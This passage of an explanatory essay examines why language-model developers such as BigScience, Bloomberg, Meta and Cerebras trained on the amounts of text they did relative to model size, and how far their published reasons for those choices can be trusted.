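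*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) generalizes this, describing models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained so that they are cheap to run. That is too strong for small models. BigScience trained a 559-million-parameter version of BLOOM on 341 billion tokens, or 610 per parameter, more than twice Llama 2-7B's ratio. It planned the same number of tokens for every size because that was how much text it had. OpenAI built the smallest version of GPT-3, which had an even higher ratio, to study scaling. *TinyLlama* (2024) was mainly an attempt to see how a small model behaves when trained on much more text than Chinchilla's law suggests.

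None of the developers whose models had ratios below 20 argued for a low ratio. BigScience and Bloomberg both knew that Chinchilla's law called for about a trillion tokens or more, but both used fewer. BigScience had fixed its model's size before the law came out, while Bloomberg used the law to choose its model's size but didn't have enough text to match. Scarce text helps explain the low ratio in both cases. None of the seven developers in the table said that they chose a higher ratio because the supply of text was growing.

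### How reliable are the published reasons?

The best evidence of a developer's reasons is a calculation it made before training. Bloomberg started from its compute budget and showed each step, including the one where it departed from Chinchilla's recommendation. BigScience did the same with a scaling law that it later admitted was outdated, so it is unlikely to have reworked its account afterward to look better. Penedo and colleagues published their target for Falcon's data three months before Falcon-180B came out. Meta published its reasons for LLaMA and Llama 2 with the finished models, and neither paper includes a calculation that leads to 1 trillion, 1.4 trillion or 2 trillion tokens.

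Several developers also had an interest in giving the reasons they did. Cerebras used its models to show how easily its chips could train large networks, and a series of compute-optimal models suited that purpose. Google's account of PaLM 2 is advertising. Meta was not running LLaMA as a paid service in February 2023, so its argument about inference was at least partly about what other people could afford to run. A developer that serves its own models pays for inference itself and might choose a different ratio of tokens to parameters.

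A paper may mention only one of several reasons for a decision. LLaMA-65B's 1.4 trillion tokens are consistent with Chinchilla's law, with the inference argument and with the amount of text Meta had prepared. The paper doesn't show which of these mattered most. To show that, Meta would have had to say what it would have done with twice as much text or half as many expected users.

The largest gap in the public record is at the companies with the most users. ChatGPT had far more users in 2023 than most of these developers' models ever had, so OpenAI probably had one of the strongest reasons to reduce inference costs. But it did not publish GPT-4's parameter count or training token count, or explain why it chose them.
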